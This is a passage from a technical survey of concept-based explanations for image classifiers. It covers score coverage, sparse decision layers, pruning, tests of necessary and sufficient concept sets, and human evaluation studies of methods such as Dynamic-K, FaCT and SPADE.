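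On ImageNet, the units averaged 4.9 concepts each, so someone would have to name and check almost 250 concepts for the 50 units. The number depends partly on which statistical criterion is used. On CUB, switching to another common criterion raised the average from 2.6 to 3.4 concepts per unit but hardly changed the prediction sets.

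## How many concepts an explanation needs and how much of the score they cover

Score coverage is the fraction of a class score that the listed units or concepts supply. It grows with the length of the list, so the full description is a curve. Sort the contributions from largest to smallest, call them *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and add them up one at a time:

coverage(*n*) = (*C*<sub>1</sub> + … + *C<sub>n</sub>*) / *D*

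One can then read off how much five units cover, or how many units it takes to reach 80%, 90% or 95%. Both answers depend on the denominator *D*. In the earlier four-unit example, the contributions to class A were 2.0, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.2. The net score is 3.3, the positive contributions add up to 3.5, and the absolute values add up to 3.7:

| Units listed | Share of the net score | Share of the positive part | Share of the absolute values |
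|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 57% | 54% |
| 2 | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| 3 | 106% | 100% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Three units cover 106% of the net score because the fourth unit lowers it. Reaching 95% takes two units if the denominator *D* is the net score and three if *D* is the positive part, so a coverage figure means little without its denominator.

When the net score is the denominator, negative contributions make the list shorter. If the negative contribution were −2.0, the first unit alone would cover 133% of the score, and a list that stopped there would omit a unit with an equally large negative contribution. The first unit would still make up 57% of the positive total, so that total is a steadier denominator, but it ignores negative contributions. An explanation that uses it should also give their total.

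Coverage of a single class score is also ambiguous, because it can change when the probabilities do not. In the example, subtracting 1 from unit 1's weight for both classes changes no probability, but unit 2 alone then covers 92% of A's score, whereas two units were needed to pass 90% in the original network. Coverage of A's lead over B stays the same, with unit 2 supplying 88% of the positive part of that lead in both versions.

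### Five concepts and 98%

Sun and colleagues trained networks with Dynamic-K, which adds up only the *K* largest contributions to each class. They claim that with *K* = 5, more than 95% of the classes in Places365 can be represented by at most five concepts each. They also claim that fewer than five concepts explain about 98% of a single prediction, leaving a residual of 2%, compared with 45% for an ordinary network.

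Training limited each class to at most five units on any one image, the same number as in the first claim. The claim therefore mostly restates that each class used the same few units across images, and it doesn't show that a canal or a stadium requires five concepts. Networks trained with *K* = 5 and *K* = 100 were about equally accurate, so accuracy is no evidence for five either.

The comparison in the second claim uses two different measures. The 45% comes from applying basis decomposition to an ordinary network, and is the part of the score that a few labelled concept directions fail to reproduce. The 2% is the part contributed by units not on the list. These measures can differ greatly for the same score. In the earlier example with "hedge" and "flower", basis decomposition left a residual of −27% for the second image, whereas a list of two units, contributing 5 and 1, covers the whole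 score of 6.

A fair comparison would use one measure for both networks, but the main paper doesn't report the size of the residual that basis decomposition leaves in a Dynamic-K network, or how much of an ordinary network's score its top five units cover. Sun and colleagues do cite ablation work as evidence that 5 to 10 units dominate the classification score in ordinary networks, so the gap on a shared measure is probably smaller than the one between 2% and 45%.

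The 45% may also be for a single picture. In Zhou and colleagues' picture of a living room, wall (25%), sofa (9%) and table (6%) cover 40% of the score, other concepts cover about 20%, and the residual is 40%. The residual for the topiary garden is 46%. But their average residual for a ResNet-50 trained on places is 65.9%, so an ordinary network may do worse on this measure than Sun and colleagues suggest.

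### Whether training builds in the coverage

The meaning of the 98% also depends on whether the network still selects the top *K* contributions when it classifies a new image. Sun and colleagues define the class score as the largest possible sum of at most *K* products and draw the selection as a step in the forward pass, which suggests that it does. But in the caption to their example explanations, they define the score as a sum over all units.

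If the selection stays on with *K* = 5, five units cover 100% of every score by construction, so the only finding is that one or more of the five add very little. The selection also leaves out negative contributions, so the net score equals its positive part.

If the network adds up all 512 units, the 98% is a measurement, but training largely determined the result in advance. Suppose the 507 units outside a class's top five all have weights below 0.001 in absolute value, as about 99% of the decision layer's weights did, and an average activation of 0.5. Together they can change the score by at most 507 × 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.25, which is 2% of a score of 12.5. Whether or not the network adds up all the units, high coverage is much stronger evidence that the constraint worked than that people can understand the predictions.

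### Coverage and the quality of the labels

A unit counts toward coverage even if its label is poor. For a picture of a stadium, the Dynamic-K network's explanation included "stadium baseball" and "football field", while the ordinary network's included "toilet" and "bakery shop". The first list is clearly better, but coverage would not show this, because listing enough of the ordinary network's units would also bring its coverage to 98%. Even in the better list, "stadium baseball" nearly repeats the prediction.

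Suppose the units labelled "airplane cabin", "cockpit" and "laundromat" supply 50%, 30% and 18% of the score for "airplane cabin". Together they cover 98% of the score, but only the 30% from "cockpit" gives a reader useful information about the evidence. A stricter measure would count a contribution only if the unit's label had passed a separate test and did not name the class itself.

In the extreme case of this problem, one could treat any trained network's class scores as a new layer of hidden units and add a decision layer that connects each unit only to its own class, with weight 1. The predictions would not change, and each class would have one hidden unit that supplies 100% of its score on every image. The explanation for an airplane cabin would be "airplane cabin, 100%". This covers the whole score with one "concept" but explains nothing, because the network recognises the cabin in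 the layers before that unit.

Trained networks can come close to this case, as Dynamic-K did with *K* = 1 on CIFAR-10. When very few units cover a very large share of the score, readers should therefore check whether those units are class detectors.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use a measure that can help answer it. For each concept *k*, they calculate the fraction *p<sub>k</sub>*(*c*) of its total activation that falls on images of class *c*, and then the entropy

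*H<sub>k</sub>* = −Σ<sub>c</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>*(*c*) ln *p<sub>k</sub>*(*c*)

The entropy is 0 for a concept active on only one class, 0.69 for one equally active on two, and 6.9 for one equally active on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Even near the output, the FaCT networks contained concepts with both low and high entropy. A concept for fox heads was active on only two classes, while one for animal eyes was shared by many species. Like the test of generality for QPM's units, entropy can reveal class detectors but not polysemantic units.

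### Counts from other methods

Later papers also report how many concepts their explanations need, but they count different things:

| Source | Concepts available | What the count covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 512 units | About 98% of one class score | Fewer than 5 |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | 8,192 or 16,384 | 80% of the positive part of one class score | Far fewer than are active in the image |
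| Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name* | 8,192 in the ResNet-50 version | 90% of one class score | Very few, at a small cost in accuracy |
| *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* | 3,000 for ImageNet | Everything that any class uses | 21 on average |

Covering 98% of the score can take many more concepts than covering 80%. Suppose there are many contributions, each 90% as large as the one before it. Covering 80% of the score then takes 16 concepts, 90% takes 22 and 98% takes 38. If each contribution is half as large as the one before, the same thresholds take 3, 4 and 6 concepts. A published count for one threshold is therefore not enough to work out the counts for others.

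FaCT activates at most 16 concepts at each of the 49 positions in the last block of ResNet-50, so up to 784 different concepts could be active in one image. Explaining a single class score takes far fewer, because the active concepts are shared across all the classes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that networks with more active concepts per image were more accurate, and that earlier layers needed more active concepts to reach the same accuracy.

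The few early-layer concepts that are active on every image probably supply a large part of many scores, since removing only a handful of concepts from those layers lowered accuracy sharply. They count towards the 80% even though their presence doesn't distinguish one image from another. Measuring contributions from each concept's average activation, rather than from zero, would probably remove much of their share.

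Rao and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the image features of CLIP, the image-caption model, and name each of its concepts by using CLIP to find the closest match among 20,000 common English words. A linear layer without biases then computes the class scores from these concepts, so their contributions add up to each score exactly. But the weights can be negative, and the 90% is a share of the net score, so images with strong evidence both for and against a class may seem to need fewer concepts than they do.

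The names vary in quality. For pictures of a junkyard, the main concepts included "corrosion" and "abandoned", but also "toaster", apparently because of a corroded surface. All three count equally towards the 90%. Rao and colleagues asked 22 people to rate 15 of the concepts, chosen to include good, middling and poor matches between concept and name. The concepts with the poorest matches were the least consistent, and some seemed to have no clear meaning. Some consistent concepts had inaccurate names, which a larger vocabulary might fix.

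A short list of concepts can still be very useful when the names are good. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. They kept only the five largest weights for each class, so five concepts covered 100% of the score by construction. The concepts for "waterbird" were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing", which suggests that the classifier relied partly on the background. Removing the concepts that did not refer to birds raised accuracy on test pictures with mixed backgrounds from 82.8% to 89.4%. The task has only two classes, so the result is little evidence of how many concepts ImageNet would need.

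*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* counts concepts but doesn't measure their share of the score. Its networks subtract a learned threshold from each concept's activation and set negative results to zero, so most concepts are zero on any given image. On ImageNet, an average of 21 out of 3,000 concepts per image were nonzero. Apart from any biases, these 21 supply the scores of all 1,000 classes, and a single class may use only some of them. The 21 is therefore not directly comparable with "fewer than five", which refers to one class and leaves out part of its score.

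The selection lowered ImageNet accuracy from 79.6% to 79.0%. It kept 51 of 1,825 concepts on Places365 and 81 of 200 on the CUB bird pictures. The list may be harder to shorten for CUB because similar birds differ in many small ways, but the penalty on active concepts also differed between datasets, so the counts partly reflect that setting.

In the same work, sparse weights made the classifier rely too heavily on a single concept, so the researchers randomly switched off 20% of the concepts during training to spread the evidence more widely. This sometimes improved accuracy, although the version that relied on one concept would have looked better by a coverage count.

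### Short lists for human readers

An explanation should use few concepts because people can take in only a few at a time. *Less is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) cites the well-known estimate of about seven items. Concept relevance propagation can produce about 8,000 heatmaps for one image in ResNet-34, one for each unit. Kondapaneni and colleagues reduce these to ten by keeping the maps with the most relevance and then looking for ten non-negative patterns that, combined in varying amounts, approximately reproduce those maps.

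To see what is lost by using only ten maps, they marked the features that experts use to identify five species of bird, such as waxwings and sparrows, in 300 pictures. They then measured how well the best-matching map overlapped each feature. The ten maps scored only slightly lower than a set about thirty times as large, even though the test favours larger sets. A larger set has more chances to match each feature, and only the best match counts.

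This is coverage of the features experts look for, which can differ from coverage of the class score. If the network relies on a branch behind the bird, a list that omits the branch may cover every expert feature and still miss much of the score. The ten patterns also mix relevance from many units and aren't assigned contributions that add up to the score. They are better suited to comparing a network with an expert than to accounting for one prediction.

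### Whether sparse weights are enough

Dynamic-K reduces the number of units each class uses. Pruning is a more general way to make a network sparse, by removing individual weights from all its layers. If unnecessary weights make units hard to understand, pruning should make the units easier to name.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested this on ResNet-50 with ImageNet. They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training and retrained the network. All the units stayed in place, so each pruned network could still have as many nameable units as the original. After each round, they used Network Dissection to count how many of 2,048 units in the later layers matched a concept with an IoU above 0.05.

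The count hardly changed until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then fell gradually. Accuracy began to fall at about the same point. Three networks with different starting weights gave similar results. Pruning to 16.8% therefore did little harm to the units' labels but did not improve them. Heavier pruning was most likely to remove concepts for objects and whole scenes.

With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that originally had a label still had one, and about 70% of those had the same one. So only about 56% of the originally labelled units kept the same label, even though the total number of labelled units hardly changed.

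This is good evidence that having few weights is not enough to make units easier to name, at least in this network and by this lenient standard. It does not directly contradict Sun and colleagues' finding that Dynamic-K raised Network Dissection scores, because Dynamic-K limits how many units can contribute to each class while the hidden layers are still learning, whereas pruning can leave many small contributions. Frankle and Bau did not measure how concentrated the contributions were.

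Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, found signs that heavier pruning can harm a network before its accuracy falls. They trained a ResNet-18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and pruned up to 70% of its weights. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% throughout. For the class "parachute", they used CRAFT, a method that extracts concepts from image patches and ranks them by how much changing each concept affects the output.

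In the original network, the top concept was brightly coloured canopies against a blue sky. The main concepts stayed clear with 10% or 20% of the weights removed. From 30% on, they increasingly mixed parachutes with water, folds of fabric and unrelated textures. At 70%, most concepts other than the top one were mixed or irrelevant.

This evidence is weaker than Frankle and Bau's, because it covers one class and the researchers judged the concepts by eye. They also extracted ten concepts at every level of pruning, so if a pruned network relied on fewer patterns, the last of the ten might hardly have mattered to its predictions. Still, both results can be true, because the number of units with a label may stay the same while the combinations of units that matter to a class become less clear.

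### Pruning for a single image

Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, prune the network separately for each image they want to explain. They first make many altered copies of the image by cropping it, changing its colours or hiding parts of it. They run the copies through the network and record the inputs *X* and outputs *Y* of every layer. For each layer, they then look for weights *W* that minimise

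‖*W X* − *Y*‖²

while allowing only a fixed fraction of the weights to differ from zero. The result is a sparse network that behaves much like the original on this image and its altered copies. Some of the last layers of ResNet-50 could lose at least 95% of their weights. The most precise version takes about 16 minutes per image, and the fastest takes about three seconds.

Pruning is meant to remove the connections that make a unit respond to things not in the image. In a small demonstration, a network learned to recognise points inside either of two circles, one larger than the other. A standard method for finding the input that most activates the output unit always led to the larger circle, but after pruning for a point in the smaller circle, it led to the smaller one. With real photographs, the pictures generated for the "lighter" class unit showed a matchstick head after pruning for a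 misclassified matchstick and a flame after pruning for a misclassified spotlight.

To test heatmaps against a known answer, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues trained a network to give a wrong class whenever a certain emoji appeared in the image. A good heatmap should rank the emoji's pixels above the rest. SPADE raised the ranking score, averaged over ten heatmap methods, from 91.0% to 96.6%. Making only the decision layer sparse, which is mainly meant to shorten the list of units, raised it to just 91.5%.

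SPADE's advantage in this test is partly due to tuning, because the researchers chose how much to prune from each layer by maximising the same kind of score. On ordinary images, they added pixels in order of importance and tracked the original network's confidence. The fast version raised the average score from 44.2% to 47.2%, but it lowered the score of LIME, the method that scored highest without pruning, from 73.2% to 65.4%.

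Volunteers also saw a picture generated for a class unit and were asked which of two regions in a photograph activated that unit. Their answers agreed with a heatmap of the original network in 57% of cases without SPADE and 70% with it. Much of the gain came from a drop in undecided answers, from 23% to 13%.

These results suggest that removing connections can clarify what a unit responded to in one image, even though general pruning did not make units easier to name. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues say that SPADE is not designed to show all the concepts that activate a unit, and that they need more evidence that it works by separating mixed concepts. SPADE also prunes the network separately for each image, so if a unit looks like a flame detector in one image and a matchstick detector in another, an explanation of the original network must still include both names.

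## Testing whether contribution scores are right and useful

Someone who presents a list of contributions may be claiming that the numbers add up to the class score, that they predict what would happen if some units changed, or that they help people understand the network. Adding up the numbers is enough to check the first claim, but the second requires experiments on the network and the third requires experiments with people.

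### Contributions that add up but predict little

The two small networks from earlier each have two units and a score of 1. The first needs both units to reach that score, while the second needs either unit alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values credit each unit with 0.5 in both networks. These contributions correctly add up to 1, but removing unit 1 lowers the score by 1 in the first network and not at all in the second, rather than by 0.5.

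A correct total also doesn't show that an explanation describes the network. Chen and colleagues train a second network to choose a weight for every concept detector in each image, so that the weighted detections add up to roughly the original score. Suppose the score is 6 and three detectors output 2, 1 and 3. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 give the right total, but so do 3, 0 and 0. Chen and colleagues warn that training tends to settle on very few concepts, so they pull the weights towards rough gradient-based estimates early in training and gradually relax the pull. The concepts in the explanation therefore depend partly on those estimates, and a short list may result from how the second network was trained rather than from how the original network works.

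In the last hidden layer, setting a unit to zero lowers the class score by exactly that unit's contribution, so a removal test that measures the score can't fail there. Removal tests are informative when they are done on earlier layers or check whether the prediction changes.

### Necessary and sufficient sets

A set of units is sufficient for a prediction if keeping it preserves the prediction, whatever happens to the other units. Here, a set is necessary if removing it changes the prediction. Suppose the two small networks recognise a class when the score is above 0.5. In the first network, the smallest sufficient set contains both units, and each unit is necessary on its own. In the second, either unit is sufficient on its own, and only the pair is necessary.

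*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* gives a real example like the second network. In the paper's dense layer for classifying ten kinds of place, the top ten units were enough for nearly all the correct predictions but necessary for few of them.

Canizales and colleagues search for such sets among concepts instead of units. They call a smallest sufficient set an abductive explanation and a smallest necessary set a contrastive one. They take their concept directions from CLIP's text encoder and use a linear map to convert the classifier's activations to CLIP's and back. One of their methods erases a concept by removing the activations' component along its direction while keeping their components along the directions of the remaining concepts.

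Sufficiency can't be checked fully with a large vocabulary, because testing a set of two concepts out of 300 would mean trying 2<sup>298</sup> combinations of the others. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. It is then enough to erase every concept outside the set together and check whether the prediction stays the same. They report experimental support for this assumption, but it can fail when a restored concept is evidence against the class.

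The earlier four-unit example is such a case. With unit 1 alone, class A scores 2.0 and class B scores 1.8, so unit 1 would pass the quick check as sufficient for A. Restoring unit 3, which counts against A, changes the scores to 1.8 and 2.1, so the network predicts B. Unit 2 is sufficient, because A leads by at least 1.0 whichever other units are present.

One image can have many valid explanations. For cars that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, one search found an average of about 548 sufficient sets and 1,602 necessary sets per image. A list of the five largest contributions may contain one of these sets, but it can't be the only valid explanation. Images often share explanations, though. In most of the groups of images that Canizales and colleagues studied, ten or fewer explanations were enough to give every image at least one, and sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than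 larger sets did.

When CLIP itself classified satellite pictures, some of the most widely applicable explanations were strange, such as "fairy" and "coal" for fields of annual crops. The network may rely on an odd pattern, or the direction for "fairy" may overlap with something common in pictures of fields. Erasing the direction changes the prediction in either case, so the experiment can show that a direction matters but not that its name is right.

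### Activations the network has never seen

Removal can also mislead by putting the network in a state that no real image produces. Suppose a unit's activation *h* is between 2 and 4 on every real image, and a later unit outputs max(0, 2 − *h*), which is 0 for all of them. Setting *h* to zero makes the later unit output 2, which may raise the score of an unrelated class. This effect of removal is real, but it plays no part in ordinary predictions. Setting *h* to its average would avoid the problem here, although setting many units in a layer to their averages may also produce a state that no real image does.

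Canizales and colleagues had a related problem with one of their three erasure methods, which rewrites the activations as a combination of a few concepts, then rebuilds them without the concept to be erased. In two VGG19 networks, the rebuilding often changed the prediction even when they erased nothing, so they dropped the method for those networks. Running an intervention with nothing removed takes little extra work, and without this check a researcher could mistake damage caused by the procedure for an effect of erasing the concept.

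### Removing channels, or keeping only a few

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* showed that classes depend on small groups of units. It didn't test contributions, though, because it measured each unit's importance by the damage from removing it.

Melander and colleagues provide a more direct test with CODEC, which finds groups of channels that contribute together. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they chose the group whose presence across images best matched the class. They removed either the group's most heavily weighted channels or all the other channels, and compared the effect on that class with the effect on a randomly chosen class.

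For "black widow", removing 2% of a layer's channels greatly reduced accuracy on pictures of the spider and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, eliminating a class took fewer channels when the groups came from contributions rather than activations. Removal became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7 of the network's 16, counting from zero. The method also worked for broader categories. Removing the channels associated with dogs from the later blocks stopped the network from recognising dogs, with little effect on other classes.

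General damage can't explain these results, because the network could still classify the other classes. The opposite test is harder to interpret. When Melander and colleagues kept only the selected channels, the network could still classify the chosen class, and accuracy on other classes was close to zero. A network that labeled every picture "black widow" would produce the same two results. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the reduced network gives that label to other pictures.

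On the vision transformer, the overall effects were weaker, but the contrast between activations and contributions was sharper. In some types of layer, groups based on activations matched the classes better than groups based on contributions. Yet in the deeper half of the network, removing the activation groups from the main stream of features reduced performance on other classes more than on the class they matched. Evidently, a group of units can reliably indicate that a class is present without supporting the network's decision for that class. Removing a whole attention layer from one block reduced performance by only about 10%, because information could bypass it.

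### Classifiers made from a few units

Leino and colleagues took the first fully connected layer of VGG16, which has 4,096 units, and built a separate classifier for each of five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They ranked the units by influence, the gradient averaged over images of the class. They kept those with the strongest positive and negative influence, set the rest to zero and asked only whether the network predicted the class or something else. For comparison, they did the same with the most active units. The table gives the share of each class's images that the best version of each classifier recognised:

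| Class | Original network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 14% | 71% | 21% |
| Bonnet | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| Park bench | 52% | 71% | 63% |
| Sloth bear | 36% | 75% | 44% |
| Pelican | 65% | 95% | 79% |

None of the classifiers gave false alarms, so they were not simply naming the class for every picture.

Leino and colleagues report that as few as 1% of the units, or about 41, could match the original network. Their detailed results for one class show how the number of units matters. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of the class's images that the classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Leino and colleagues obtained these scores when they kept only units with positive influence:

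| Units kept | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 0.74 |
| 128 | 0.66 |
| All 4,096, including those with negative influence | 0.69 |

Sixteen units did better than the full layer, but the score fell beyond 32. The best combination, 512 units with positive influence and 512 with negative influence, scored 0.94. By contrast, classifiers made from the most active units recognised nothing when they used about 1% of the layer, and they needed at least half of it to match the original.

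A small group of units therefore holds enough information to recognise a class, and influence is much better than activation at finding that group. But the small classifiers behave differently from the full network. The original network missed 86% of the chainsaws, while the reduced one missed 29%. The units that Leino and colleagues removed must have helped cause the extra misses, probably by supporting other classes. The remaining units could explain how the network can recognise a chainsaw, but not why it missed a particular one.

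In another experiment, Leino and colleagues switched units off in order of influence and tracked the network's output for the predicted class. A single ranking for the whole class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each image. So the same units seem to matter for most images of a class, at least in the five classes they tested.

### Deleting FaCT's concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT's contributions on 400 images, eight from each of 50 ImageNet classes. They deleted concepts in order from the largest contribution to the smallest and recorded the score of the top class and the overall accuracy. Both fell faster than when they ranked concepts by saliency or by the Sobol index, especially in earlier layers. Saliency uses the gradient of the score. The Sobol index measures how much of the variation in the score each concept accounts for when combinations of concepts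 are randomly masked.

The Sobol index was at a disadvantage because Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used only an eighth of the sampling that an earlier method had used for much smaller sets of concepts, so its ranking was probably noisy. Even with this reduced sampling, it took more than 32,000 forward passes per image for up to 16,384 concepts. The comparison also leaves out activation times gradient and integrated gradients, which are closer to FaCT's contributions and would have been harder to beat.

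In early layers, deleting the few concepts that are active on every image made accuracy collapse, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues repeated the test with those concepts kept. Accuracy no longer collapsed, and FaCT's contributions still produced the steepest fall, so that result doesn't depend on deleting the always-active concepts.

These concepts may be necessary for every prediction. But their effect may be partly an artefact, because the later layers were never trained without them. Since they don't distinguish one image from another, an explanation should list them separately, like a bias.

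### Testing groups of units with statistical guarantees

Ranking units by contribution always produces a top ten, even if none of the ten carries reliable information about the class. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing*, from October 2026, works down a tree of units and tests whether each group carries information that the rest of its layer lacks. The method, CUTTIE, can use either activations or relevance as the units' scores. It builds the tree on one sample of inputs. On a second sample, it uses the rest of the layer to predict both the true outcome and the scores of the units in a group. If the two predictions' errors are correlated, the group carries extra information about the outcome.

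The *p*-value threshold is stricter for smaller groups of units. In a layer of 32 units with an error limit of 5%, the *p*-value must be below 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a group of eight and 0.0016 for a single unit. These thresholds keep the chance of any false finding in the layer at or below 5% if the predictions from the rest of the layer are accurate enough.

The researchers checked the method on simulated DNA sequences, where they knew the right answer. The 32 units fell into four groups of eight: informative and used by the network, informative but unused, used but uninformative, and neither. With enough data, testing activations found both informative groups, while testing relevance found only the units that were informative and used. Picking the units with the largest scores included a wrong one in almost every run and found only about half of the right ones.

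Redundant units were harder to separate. When pairs of units detected patterns that nearly always occurred together, the method needed 2,000 to 4,000 sequences to identify single units reliably, but 200 were usually enough to detect that a pair mattered. Reporting the pair is more accurate than choosing one unit, and better than dismissing both on the grounds that neither adds much to the other.

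CUTTIE tests whether a unit carries information about the true outcome, not about the network's output. By design, it excludes the eight units that were used but uninformative. Those units did change the network's output, so an explanation of a prediction should include them, especially when the prediction is wrong. CUTTIE is therefore better for finding units that detect something real than for finding the cause of an error. A unit that fails the test may still be informative, since the sample may be too small or another unit may carry the same information.

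The method selected 112 of the 352 units in a real network that predicts DNA activity in 12 types of zebrafish cell. Many of the selected units detected known biological patterns. The researchers have not tried the method on images.

### What the human studies measured

Zhou and colleagues evaluated basis decomposition with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw two explanations of the same prediction, one from "Robot A" and one from "Robot B", and rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. Each comparison had 200 ratings from at least 40 workers. On average, workers preferred basis decomposition to class activation maps, Grad-CAM and single units with Network Dissection labels. Some liked its extra detail, while others preferred the simplicity of a single heatmap.

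Zhou and colleagues present the result as evidence that their explanations are more faithful as well as easier to interpret. But the workers could not see what the network had computed, so they could judge only whether an explanation seemed sensible. If a network recognises a crosswalk partly through its "airplane" concept, a faithful explanation should look unreasonable, and it would score lower on this test for that reason. The explanations also had at most four heatmaps, although the unnamed residual supplied most of the average score in a ResNet-50.

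A second experiment came closer to measuring usefulness. The two robots were different networks that had made the same prediction, and workers saw the same kind of explanation for both. One was always a ResNet-50, and the other was AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-18 or a mirror-image copy of the ResNet-50. With basis decomposition, workers tended to rate the ResNet-50 as more reasonable than the three shallower networks and about as reasonable as its copy. They did about as well or slightly worse with Grad-CAM, and clearly worse with class activation maps.

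It is useful if people can spot the better network from a single picture, but the labels also differed in quality. The classifiers that define the concept directions worked better for ResNet-50 than for the three shallower networks, and worst for AlexNet. Workers may have picked the better network because its labels fitted the picture better, not because its reasoning was better. The mirrored copy doesn't rule this out, because its labels should be about as good as the original's.

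Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers about concepts rather than predictions. They randomly selected 200 FaCT concepts and 60 plain channels from a DenseNet-121, half from an early layer and half from a late one. Volunteers saw the ten images that most activated each concept or channel and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the images shared a single understandable concept. In both layers, the volunteers found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the channels. Each version of a concept went to one of ten groups, so only about four people rated it, but the random selection makes the overall comparison fairly convincing.

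The study also tested whether maps of the relevant pixels help. One group rated each FaCT concept with maps, and a different group rated it without them. Maps raised the average rating, by about half a point in the early layer. Some gains were much larger, such as 2.5 points for a concept that responded to upward curves, which are hard to notice in a whole photograph. These larger gains probably overstate the benefit, because they are the most extreme results from a large set of concepts with few ratings each. The chart of the effect also covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without maps. Some of these will have scored low by chance and would have improved on a second rating even without maps.

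These ratings also test the automatic consistency score that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use for FaCT. For late-layer concepts, the score's ranking correlated positively with each of the 38 volunteers' ratings, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. The automatic score therefore seems a reasonable substitute for asking people whether a concept is clear.

People may understand a network's concepts and still be unable to predict what it will do. In FaCT's basketball picture, which the model classified as volleyball, the concepts for a ball and for jerseys supported both classes. A volunteer could give both concepts a 5 and still not know which sport the model would choose. Researchers could show people the contributions for several pictures, then ask them to predict the model's answer for a new picture, or its answer after one concept is removed. They could check these predictions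 against the model's actual answers, which they can't do with ratings.
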